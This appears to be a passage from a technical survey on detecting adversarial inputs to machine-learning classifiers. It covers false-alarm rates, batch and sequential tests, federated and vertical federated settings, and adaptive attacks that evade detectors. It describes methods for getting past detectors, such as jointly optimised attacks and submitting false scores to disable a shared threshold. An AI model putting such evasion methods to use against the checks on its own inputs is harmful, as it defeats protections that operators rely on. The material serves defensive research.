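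AdvScan and EMShepherd compare each input with clean inputs of the class the model predicted. An auditor with 50 clean images spread evenly over ten classes has five per class, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. If the auditor sets each class's threshold at the highest of its five scores, the average false-alarm rate is 17%, and there is a 40% chance that at least one class has a rate above 45%.

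A single threshold for all classes keeps the average false alarm rate at 2%, but can hide large differences between classes. If ten classes are equally common, nine might never cause a false alarm while the tenth causes one 20% of the time. An average rate of 1% in every class would require 99 clean images per class, or 990 in all. Participants in federated learning might collect that many between them, if their data are similar enough to combine.

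### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate raises 95 real alarms. It also raises 9,999 false ones, because 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs set it off. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. If a person needs one minute to check each alarm, checking them all takes 168 hours.

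A better detection rate hardly helps, since catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Setting a threshold that low in false alarms from clean scores takes more than 10,000 clean inputs, even if that rate is guaranteed only on average.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false, and Bates and colleagues prove that it works with conformal p-values. For m inputs and a limit q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. With 50 clean images, no p-value can be below 1/51, so at a limit of 10% the procedure would flag either none of 1,000 inputs or at least 197. To pick out the 95 detectable attacks in the million at that limit, the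 service would need roughly 95,000 clean inputs. This guarantee, too, is an average over possible reference sets.

AUROC doesn't show this problem because it compares one adversarial input with one clean input at a time, so it stays the same whether attacks make up half of the inputs or one in 10,000. It also includes every threshold, even those with far too many false alarms to use. One detector might score 95% of adversarial inputs above every clean input and the other 5% below them all. A second might score every adversarial input above 95% of clean inputs and below the remaining 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. On the million inputs, the first can catch 95 attacks without a false alarm, while the second raises 49,995 false alarms before it catches any.

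### Testing a batch

A single input may give too little evidence for an alarm, but a defender can also ask whether a whole batch differs from clean data. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they get further apart. A common form of the statistic is

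MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are two different clean inputs, and y and y′ are two different inputs from the batch. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. If the average similarity is 0.6 among the clean inputs, 0.7 within the batch and 0.5 between the two sets, the result is 0.3.

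To see how large a value chance alone can produce, the defender mixes the two sets, draws two new sets at random and recalculates the statistic. Grosse and colleagues did this 10,000 times per test and raised an alarm if the p-value was below 5%. The table shows the smallest batch for which all 200 repetitions of the test raised an alarm. The DREBIN dataset describes Android apps, and the MicroRNA dataset describes blood samples from people with and without breast cancer.

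| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | Attack on an SVM | Attack on a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | More than 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | – | 50 |

The test works on the inputs, so an outsider can run it without access to the model. But every suspicious batch in the experiment contained only adversarial inputs, and FGSM could change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.275 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 70/255. The test missed the attack on the decision tree, which changed an average of one pixel per digit. Grosse and colleagues add that later work evaded their approach with optimisation-based attacks.

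The test can't show which inputs are adversarial, because the statistic is a single number computed from averages over the whole batch. The defender can't test inputs one at a time either, since the second average needs pairs of inputs from the batch. An alarm doesn't prove that an attack occurred. Mirroring clean MNIST digits raised the MMD from 0.105 to 0.306, slightly more than FGSM did at ε = 0.07.

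An outsider could instead combine the conformal p-values of a batch, using any detector that gives scores. Fisher's method adds up −2 · log p over the batch and raises an alarm if the sum is too large. However, all the p-values depend on the same reference set of clean images. If those images have low scores, every p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large samples, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an average rate of 20.5% when the batch is three times the size of the reference set. For one reference set in ten, the rate is above 71%. Their correction brings the average back to 5%.

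### Smaller and mixed batches

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a batch test that needs fewer inputs. It compares how widely the model's internal features are spread in the two sets, and how much those features vary when the defender adds random noise to each input. On CIFAR-10, against PGD attacks at ε = 4/255, it detected every batch of ten adversarial images, while a recent MMD test detected 29%. Running the test requires the model's internal features, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model.

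Real batches probably contain mostly clean inputs. The table shows how often USAD raised an alarm for PGD at 8/255, with 100 clean reference images and an intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Adversarial share | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 500 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
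| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | – | 8.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

At 1%, the test did little better than random alarms. Larger batches help less and less because the strength of the evidence depends on nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference images and m is the batch size. With 100 reference images, this value cannot exceed 100, however large the batch. Zhou and colleagues also show that halving the adversarial share requires about four times as much evidence, so rare attacks can't be detected with a small reference set.

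In the example of a million inputs, if the 100 attacks were spread evenly over 1,000 batches, each batch would contain at most one, far too few to detect. If one attacker sent all 100 within a single batch of 1,000, USAD would probably detect the attack, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the other 999 batches would cause about 50 false alarms. Batch tests therefore help most when attacks arrive together and the false-alarm rate is much lower than 5%.

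Harmless changes in the data can cause more false alarms. USAD's two measures, used separately, flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. After an alarm, the defender can rank the inputs by how much each contributed to the result and examine the top ones, but the false-alarm guarantee applies only to the batch as a whole.

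When a defender discards a flagged batch, any clean inputs in it are lost. To avoid this, *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) sends the flagged batch through a network that removes noise and then classifies the denoised images. It also makes the test more sensitive by training the MMD kernel on clean and attacked images, using features from a classifier.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a method that is more practical for an outsider. It applies MMD to embeddings of the queries sent to a language model, sets the threshold by comparing clean batches with one another, and needs no access to the model's internals. However, it is designed to detect customers who try to copy a model through its answers, and adversarial inputs may not stand out in the same way.

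### Testing a stream as it arrives

A false alarm becomes more likely as a defender tests more batches. With a 5% false alarm rate per batch and independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 clean batches is 64%. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values are not generally valid if the user keeps checking them and stops when one looks significant.

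A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running total of the evidence. Suppose a detector flags 2% of clean inputs, and the defender wants to know if that share has risen to 10%. The total starts at 1. Each flagged input multiplies it by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each unflagged input multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. On clean data the average factor is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1, so the expected total stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so a defender who raises an alarm only when it reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs.

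If attacks raise the share to 10%, the total reaches 100 after an average of 55 to 74 inputs. For a detector that catches 95% of attacks, a 10% share means about one input in twelve is adversarial. Sequential tests typically need far fewer samples than tests with a fixed batch size, according to *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026).

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applies this kind of test to harmful events caused by AI systems in use. It combines several possible event rates, so the operator doesn't have to guess how strong an attack will be. The events needn't be independent, but the chance of each one on clean data, given everything before it, must never exceed the assumed rate.

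An auditor with 50 clean images can't be sure of meeting that condition. If the true false-alarm rate is 5.8% instead of the assumed 2%, clean inputs alone will push the total past 100, on average after a few hundred inputs. Assuming 5.8% from the start protects 19 out of 20 auditors, but the test will then miss any attack that doesn't raise the share of flagged inputs above 5.8%.

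## How can participants in federated learning detect adversarial inputs?

A participant in federated learning has the shared model's weights but only its own data. It can use the weights to make adversarial versions of its own images and train a detector on them, but a dishonest participant can use the same weights to prepare inputs that fool everyone else's copy of the model. The participants' data also differ, so a detection threshold that suits one hospital can cause nine times as many false alarms at another.

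### Attacks from inside a federation

Suppose several companies train an email spam filter together, and one of them then searches for a spam message that its own copy lets through. If every company has the same weights, the message will get through the other copies too.

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how well such attacks work. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 participants and compared three kinds of training. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the server averages the participants' updates and everyone gets the same model. In local training, each participant uses only its own data. FedEM is a form of personalised federated learning, which gives each participant a somewhat different model. It trains three shared models, and each participant combines them with weights that suit its own data.

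Kim and colleagues had every participant attack every other one with ten steps of PGD. To represent an outside attacker, they trained a separate model with FedAvg and used it to prepare the attacks. They also repeated the experiment with adversarial training, in which each participant attacked half of its own training images. The table shows the share of images that the participants' models classified correctly.

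| Training | Clean images | Attacks from inside | Attacks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Local | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| FedAvg, adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Local, adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| FedEM, adversarial training | 66% | 48% | 62% |

With ordinary FedAvg, the outsider did almost as much damage as the insiders. Adversarial training stopped most of the outsider's attacks, but insiders could compute new attacks on the adversarially trained model. On a set of fake and genuine news articles, FedAvg with adversarial training correctly classified 61% of the outsider's inputs and none of the insiders'.

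Personalised models resist attacks from other participants better because the attacker's model differs from the victim's. When three attackers with different data combined their perturbations, they fooled ordinary FedEM models more often, but adversarially trained FedEM models remained largely robust.

These attacks had a large ℓ2 budget of 4.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 2.6 times the largest ℓ2 norm a perturbation can have under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

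More recently, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used the smaller budget in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*. They tested federations of 10 or 100 participants that used FedProx, in which each participant trains a local model with a penalty for moving far from the shared one. The attacker prepares inputs on its own local model without ever seeing the victim's. A single attacker is enough, even if it has already left the federation.

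Xiong and colleagues tested four gradient-based attacks, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, against two kinds of network. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with the data distributed either evenly or unevenly across participants. Without a defence, accuracy on the attacked images was below 1% in all 32 combinations.

They also derived a limit on how differently an attack can affect the two models. At the start of each round, attacker and victim have the same weights, and their models move apart only as they train on different data. In simplified form, the limit is

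|loss of victim − loss of attacker| ≤ C · Σ_c |p_V(c) − p_A(c)|

Here p_A(c) and p_V(c) are the shares of class c in the attacker's and the victim's data, and C depends on the learning rate, the number of local training steps and the size of the gradients. If the attacker has half cats and half dogs and the victim has 80% cats and 20% dogs, the sum is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. (The published theorem adds two terms that its derivation multiplies. The product is the version that makes sense, because it is 0 when the two participants have the same data.)

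An attack should therefore transfer well between participants with similar data. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that different data will stop an attack. In the experiments, the loss gap tended to grow with the difference in data, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. That gave the undefended models no useful protection, since their accuracy stayed below 1% even when the data was uneven.

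Xiong and colleagues propose a defence that combines adversarial training with a learned filter that weakens the parts of an image most useful to an attacker. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, it raised the larger network's accuracy on BIM inputs from 47.38% with adversarial training alone to 56.45%. The model still misclassified more than four in ten attacked images, so a participant would have good reason to want a detector as well.

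### Why inspecting updates doesn't help

Much of the work on detection in federated learning looks for dishonest participants by examining the updates they send. For example, *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) condenses each update into fewer numbers and looks for outliers. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 200 papers, describes the security defences as aimed at poisoning, Byzantine participants (who may send arbitrary updates) and Sybil attacks (in which one attacker poses as many participants).

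A participant that only wants to fool the finished model does not need to send a harmful update. It can train honestly and use its copy of the weights to compute adversarial inputs on its own machine. Kim and colleagues point out that neither the server nor the other participants can detect this during training. The first sign of the attack is an adversarial input reaching a victim.

The federation could instead limit what insiders can do with the weights. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) proposes a defence based on trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor whose contents the device's owner can't read or change. But if the hardware hides the gradients, honest participants can't use them for detection either.

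### A detector for one participant

The simplest approach is for each participant to build its own detector. A hospital can make adversarial versions of some of its own scans, train a detector to tell them from the clean originals, and use other clean scans to set the detection threshold. Nothing leaves the hospital, and a dishonest participant doesn't receive a copy of the detector to test attacks against.

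A local threshold can also fit each participant's own data. Suppose a detector's scores on clean scans at hospitals A and B follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 0 at A and 1 at B, perhaps because B has a noisier scanner. A threshold of 2.33 gives A a false-alarm rate of 1%. At B, the same threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the average, so 9.2% of clean scans set off an alarm. To match A's 1% rate, B needs a threshold of 3.33, which it can find from its own clean scans without knowing anything about A.

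The local threshold becomes unsuitable when the hospital's intake changes. If 5% of A's patients start bringing scans from B, A's overall false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.4%, and those patients account for a third of the false alarms.

Detection also depends on how much data each participant has. If 40 participants divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 evenly, each would have 1,250, or 125 per class. Setting a separate threshold for each class with an average false-alarm rate of 1% takes 99 clean images per class, which would leave only 26 per class for building the detector.

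When data is split unevenly, a participant may have no examples of some classes. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that experiments on MNIST often give each participant only two of the ten digits. Such a participant could not set thresholds for the other eight, although the shared model can recognise them.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe FEMNIST, which groups handwritten characters by writer, so both the style and the number of examples vary between participants. Such differences may matter more to a detector than missing classes. When researchers divide CIFAR-10 by class, participants have pictures of different objects, but all from the same collection. Real hospitals have different scanners, and many detectors respond to noise and compression. Tests that divide a benchmark only by class could therefore make false alarms look rarer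 than they would be in a real federation.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far got only moderate results from detectors trained from scratch on about 90 to 700 images. They drew those images from the whole dataset, so a detector trained on one participant's skewed data might do worse on inputs unlike that data.

The shared model also changes after every round. Once training ends, the participant should rebuild any detector that relies on the model's activations or gradients, or at least check the detector on fresh clean and attacked images.

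### Fifty images from volunteers

Zhou and Patel suggest that volunteers in a federation could supply the 50 or so images that their gradient-based detector needs, but they did not test this in a federated setting. In their main experiments, they took 50 images at random from the full training set of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so their detection rates don't show what happens if the volunteers' images are unrepresentative. Even a random sample can miss a group. If one hospital holds 5% of all the scans, there is an 8% chance that none of 50 randomly chosen scans comes from it. The chance is higher if that hospital's patients are less willing to volunteer.

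Volunteers may not have to share images, because the detector needs only two numbers per image and every participant has the model weights to compute them. Volunteers could compute these numbers for 50 clean images and their attacked versions, then send only the 200 numbers. They would have to repeat this if the model changed.

How well the detector would work depends on how the federation trains its model:

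- With FedAvg, an insider has the victim's exact weights and can run BIM on them directly, which is the kind of attack the detector looks for. Even so, it missed more than half of BIM inputs when the defender didn't know the budget.
- With FedProx or personalised models, the attacker works on a slightly different model. The detector caught very few of the inputs that Zhou and Patel prepared on a substitute model, although two models from one federation are probably more alike than those were.
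- With adversarial training, the detector probably can't tell clean images from attacked ones.

Both Kim and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues also use adversarial training as the main defence in their experiments. A federation that adopts adversarial training would therefore need a different detector.

### Training one detector together

Participants could also train a detector in the same way as they train the shared model, with each using its own clean images and attacked versions of them. The aim is to minimise

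Σ_k p_k · L_k(φ)

where φ is the detector's weights, L_k is its average error on participant k's clean and attacked images, and p_k is that participant's share of all the data. The detector can learn from every scanner in the federation without any hospital sharing its scans.

Uneven data may harm this detector less than the classifier. A participant with images of only two digits has no examples of the other eight, but it can make an attacked version of every clean image, so it has equal numbers of clean and attacked images for training the detector. The content and quality of the images still vary between participants.

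A jointly trained detector might be much less accurate when the data are uneven. Federated adversarial training, which uses the same kind of attacked images for a different purpose, had this problem in Xiong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. The smaller network correctly classified 84.22% of BIM inputs when the data were even, but only 49.00% when they were uneven. Its accuracy on clean images fell much less, from 93.53% to 86.14%. Only a test on uneven data could show whether a detector suffers a similar loss.

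Some participants, such as phones, may not have enough computing power to attack many images. Kim and colleagues dealt with this in adversarial training by having participants with more computing power and similar data produce more of the attacked images. A federation could divide the work for a detector in the same way, but the weaker devices' own images would then influence the detector less.

Joint training gives a dishonest participant a working copy of the detector along with the model, and a chance to corrupt the detector by labelling attacked images as clean. Kim and colleagues tested a similar attack on classifiers, in which 10 of the 40 participants scrambled their training labels and reduced the accuracy of the ordinary models. Inspecting updates could help against corruption of the detector, because the attacker has to interfere with the detector's training.

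### One threshold for several sites

A participant with a good detector may still have too few clean images to set a reliable threshold. Conformal p-values require at least 99 clean scores for a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a clinic with 50 scans has too few, but 20 such clinics have 1,000 between them. Federated conformal prediction lets them calculate a common threshold from their scores without pooling their data.

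However, the guarantee applies only to the federation as a whole. If new clean inputs come from the sites in the same proportions as the scores, the average false-alarm rate will be as intended, but individual sites can have very different rates. The table continues the example of hospitals A and B. It assumes that they contribute the same number of scores and that an attack raises an input's score by 3 at either hospital.

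| Threshold | False alarms at A | False alarms at B | Attacks caught at A | Attacks caught at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own threshold at both (2.33) | 1.0% | 9.2% | 75% | 95% |
| Pooled threshold (3.08) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 47% | 82% |
| Each hospital's own (2.33 and 3.33) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 75% | 75% |

The pooled threshold gives an average false-alarm rate of 1%, but B has nearly twice as many false alarms as intended, and A misses more than half of the attacks because the threshold is higher than A needs. If A contributed 90% of the scores, the pooled threshold would fall to 2.59 and B's false-alarm rate would rise to 5.6%. A small clinic with unusual data could therefore end up with a worse threshold by joining a federation.

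In this example, the pooled threshold is right for both hospitals if each one standardises its scores before sharing them, by subtracting its own average and dividing by its own standard deviation. A hospital needs much less local data for this than for setting its own threshold. With 50 clean scans, its estimate of the average would typically be off by 0.14 standard deviations, which would change a false-alarm rate of 1% to between 0.7% and 1.4%.

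However, this works only if the scores have the same distribution at every hospital apart from their average and spread. If B's scanner occasionally produces very noisy images, B will have more extreme scores than A even after standardising. Each hospital should therefore test the pooled threshold on its own clean scans before using it.

A dishonest participant can also disable a pooled threshold by submitting a few false scores. With 1,000 clean scores and an intended false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags an input only if at most nine of those scores are at least as high as the input's own. If someone submits ten impossibly high scores, no input can meet that condition, and the detector never raises an alarm. Using the median of the sites' own thresholds would limit any one participant's influence, but a site with unusual data would then get a threshold that suits the other sites.

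### What shared scores reveal

Sharing a reference image's score reveals much less than sharing the image, but it can still leak information. Anyone who has the detector, the model's weights and a particular scan can compute that scan's score and look for it in a hospital's list of scores. A match to eight decimal places would be strong evidence that the scan is in the hospital's reference set. A hospital's average score may also reveal that its scanner is noisy.

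To set a common threshold, the server needs only the total number of scores above various cut-offs. It can get these totals through secure aggregation, in which participants hide their numbers with random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose three hospitals have 4, 11 and 6 clean scores above 2.5. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

- The first hospital sends 4 + 50 + 70 = 124.
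- The second sends 11 − 50 + 20 = −19.
- The third sends 6 − 20 − 70 = −84.

The three numbers add up to 21, the correct total, but the server can't tell how much each hospital contributed. With only two hospitals, each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's.

Secure aggregation also hides information that would help a defender. The server can't tell when one hospital has far more high scores than the rest, so it can't detect that the common threshold is wrong for that hospital. It also can't detect that somebody has submitted ten invented scores. If the federation also uses secure aggregation for model updates, the server can't look for outliers among them as SecureFed does, because it can't read individual updates.

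### When each party holds only some of the features

In the federations described so far, each participant has complete inputs and can run the whole model. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same people or objects. A bank may have a customer's income and account history, for example, while a financial technology firm has the same customer's online payments. Each party runs its own part of the model, and a final part combines the results:

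answer = g(f_A(x_A), f_B(x_B))

Here x_A and x_B are the two parties' features, f_A and f_B are their parts of the model, and g is the final part. Neither party can check the whole input, and each has to rely on what the other sends whenever they use the model.

*ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) shows that one party can exploit this with adversarial dominating inputs. A dominating input fixes the model's answer almost regardless of what the other party contributes, whereas an ordinary adversarial input changes the answer for one combination of features. The firm could, for example, alter a record so that the model predicts a high credit score however low the customer's income is. If payment depends on how much each party's features contribute to each answer, the attacker also collects most of the money.

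In formal terms, x_A* is a dominating input if the model's output hardly varies when x_B changes:

Var over x_B of f(x_A*, x_B) ≤ ε

Here, ε is a small limit on the output's variance. In practice, Pang and colleagues counted an input as dominating if it produced the attacker's chosen answer with at least 95% or 99% of the other party's test inputs.

To find such inputs, the attacker gets a few cooperating customers to submit known records to the other party. Only 20 were needed for MNIST, where each party had half of every image. The attacker compares the answers for slightly different records to estimate how much the other party's features matter. It then changes its own input to reduce that influence and push the answer towards the chosen class.

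The table shows how often this worked when the attacker had no access to the other party's model and kept its changes within each feature's normal variation. It also shows how many unaltered inputs were already dominating. NUS-WIDE consists of photographs and text tags.

| Dataset | Unaltered inputs, 95% | Unaltered inputs, 99% | Attack success, 95% | Attack success, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records | 25.0% | 2.1% | 54.1% | 41.1% |
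| Vehicles | 0.9% | 0.1% | 87.1% | 60.0% |
| MNIST | 0.9% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 91.3% | 43.8% |
| NUS-WIDE | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 32.8% |

Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish dominating inputs from normal ones, using equal numbers of each. Its AUROC was 0.54, close to that of random guessing. A better classifier might perform better, but the victim would still have trouble using it because the victim never sees the attacker's features.

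The definition suggests another test that doesn't require those features. A party could keep the other side's contribution fixed, replace its own features with those of many other customers, and see whether the answer changes. Judging by the figures for unaltered inputs, a test at the 95% level would wrongly flag a quarter of honest inputs on the credit records, while one at the 99% level would flag 2.1%. An attacker whose input dominated only 90% of the other party's inputs would escape both tests.

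To run this test alone, a party needs the final part of the model and the other party's contribution. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank has both, and a payment company supplies extra features for detecting credit-card fraud.

Their study concerns a related attack, in which the payment company adds the same computed noise to all its data and to its part of the model. The noise reduced the accuracy of the joint answers by 34.49% on average. Three existing detectors, which look for unusual statistics in the company's contributions, caught only 29.28% of the altered ones on average, and nearly half of their alarms were false.

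Huang and colleagues therefore propose an audit that repeats some of the company's calculations. A trusted execution environment on the company's computer, with help from the coordinator that connects the parties, recalculates a random sample of its contributions. The bank then compares the results with what the company sent. If the company tampers with a share K of its contributions, m random checks find at least one case with probability

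1 − (1 − K)^m

Huang and colleagues report a 99.99% chance of detection once K exceeds 5.4%. By this formula, that takes about 166 checks.

The audit is much less likely to catch a single adversarial input. With 166 checks among 10,000 contributions, the chance of checking any particular one is only 1.7%. The trusted hardware confirms only that the company used its stored data and the agreed model. If a customer had altered the record before the company stored it, the recalculated result would still match and the bank would not detect the change.

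## Do the detectors hold against an attacker who knows of them?

Most detectors do not hold against an attacker who knows of them. Published detection rates usually come from attacks aimed only at the classifier. When researchers also attacked the detectors, most became much less accurate, and many caught almost none of the attacks.

### Why a standard attack is a weak test

A standard attacker looks for a change δ within the budget that makes the classifier f give a wrong answer. An adaptive attacker must also keep the detector's score s at or below its alarm threshold τ:

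f(x + δ) ≠ y and s(x + δ) ≤ τ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attacker who knows of the detector must fool both it and the classifier. This is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but a vast number of changes within the budget usually fool an ordinary classifier, and the attacker needs only one that the detector misses. For each image, PGD finds one change that fools the classifier, and it ignores the detector. If 95% of PGD inputs raise an alarm, this shows only that the detector reacts to most of the changes that PGD happens to find.

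Some attacks evade detectors they weren't designed to evade. Zhou and Patel's gradient detector missed most BIM inputs made with only a few steps, and feature squeezing missed PGD. An attacker who searches for such gaps should find more.

An adaptive attack may fail because it was weak, so its failure doesn't prove that the detector is good. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) recommend attacking each detector through its own score, checking that every input stays within the budget, and reporting how often the attack fools the classifier. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether the detector stopped the attack or the attack never fooled the classifier.

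### Results from 2017 to 2021

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against a strong attack not designed to evade them. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five of the ten gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties these detectors looked for were side effects of particular attacks rather than inherent to adversarial inputs.

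Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including several detectors. They circumvented all thirteen, although the original papers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, so they concluded that adaptive tests can't be automated and must be designed for each defence.

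*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) gives one reason earlier tests were too easy. An attack that tries both to fool the classifier and to evade the detector often overshoots on one goal and fails on the other. For example, it may fool the classifier with high confidence but still be detected. The paper's better-balanced attack reduced the accuracy of four recent defences to 0% without being detected. One of the four relied on pixel statistics, as do several of the detectors that an outsider can use.

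### Tramèr's reduction

These results don't rule out that a better detector could succeed. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to every change of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to every change of size ε/2, though the classifier may be far too slow to use.

Suppose that f returns either a class or an alarm. For a clean image x with correct class y, assume that f returns y, and that for every input within ε of x it returns either y or an alarm. The new classifier handles an input z as follows:

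1. It searches all the points within ε/2 of z for one that raises no alarm.
2. It returns the class that f gives to that point.

If an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z, the search must succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and raises no alarm. The search may find some other point u instead, but

‖u − x‖ ≤ ‖u − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so u is within ε of x. By assumption, f returns either y or an alarm there, and u raised no alarm, so the answer is y.

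The reverse also holds. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, a defender can raise an alarm whenever the classifier's answer varies among the points within ε/2 of the input. A clean image raises no alarm because the classifier gives the same answer at all those points. If an attacker moves the image by at most ε, the classifier is still right at the point halfway back to the clean image, so the attacked input either raises an alarm or gets the correct class. Apart from computing time, detecting attacks within ε is therefore as hard as classifying correctly within ε/2.

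Suppose a detector is claimed to catch 95% of attacks at 8/255 on ImageNet with 5% false alarms, and is used with a classifier that is right on 800 of 1,000 clean images. False alarms remove at most 50 of the 800. If the 95% rate holds for every possible attack, undetected attacks remove at most another 40. That leaves at least 710 images, so the reduction gives a classifier with at least 71% accuracy against every attack at 4/255. Han and colleagues write that even the best adversarially trained ImageNet models hardly reach 65% under strong attacks. They don't state the budget for that figure, but 4/255 is the usual one for ImageNet.

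A detection claim that looks modest can therefore imply a classifier more robust than any known. When it does, the detector's designers are more likely to have tested it too weakly than to have made a breakthrough without noticing. Tramèr applied this check to 13 published detectors, and the claims for 11 of them implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers.

The proof doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector, even if nobody can build a fast, robust classifier, because the construction relies on an enormous search. With perturbations of up to 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, which gives up to about 10^2,931 images to check.

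The reduction also concerns every change within the budget, including those that no attacker could find in practice. A detector that only has to stop attackers with limited computing time or no access to the weights may succeed without being robust to all of these changes. And the construction assumes that f always returns the same output for the same input, so it doesn't directly cover a query monitor, whose output depends on earlier inputs, or a detector that reads a noisy power trace.

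### Training a detector on attacks against itself

*Learning to Verify* tests its detector against attacks that take the detector into account. The detector uses PID's score, which is based on a second model's confidence in the classifier's answer. Vashagh and Razavi-Far make this second model, the verifier, by copying the classifier rather than downloading a different model. They train the verifier on attacks designed to fool both models, so that it learns to give these inputs their original labels while still agreeing with the classifier on clean images. Each class has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean images.

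This method requires the classifier's weights and its whole training set, so an outsider could not use it. But the experiments also cover four simpler detectors. One needs only the model's scores and flags inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence. Another, the energy detector, combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes, and the other two examine its activations. The table shows the share of successful attacks that evaded each detector when they targeted it directly, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

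| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Low confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance between activations | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

The verifier does far better than the other detectors but still misses more than half of the attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches only 22% to 29%. The true detection rate may be lower, because each attack had to produce a wrong class chosen beforehand. An attacker who would accept any wrong class could try several and keep one that went undetected.

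The benefit comes from training on attacks against the verifier itself. Without this training, the verifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010, and 99.8% of attacks passed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also made the training attacks imitate the activations of clean images, a method they call signature guidance. This improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection slightly worse, lowering the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.832 to 0.791.

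Protection against attacks with one kind of budget didn't reliably carry over to another. With an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, 95.6% of C&W-style attacks passed on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. Image size may explain much of the difference. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 3.0 is about 1.7 times the largest ℓ2 change possible when each pixel value can change by at most 8/255. STL-10 images have nine times as many values, so at their original size 3.0 is less than 0.6 times the corresponding maximum.

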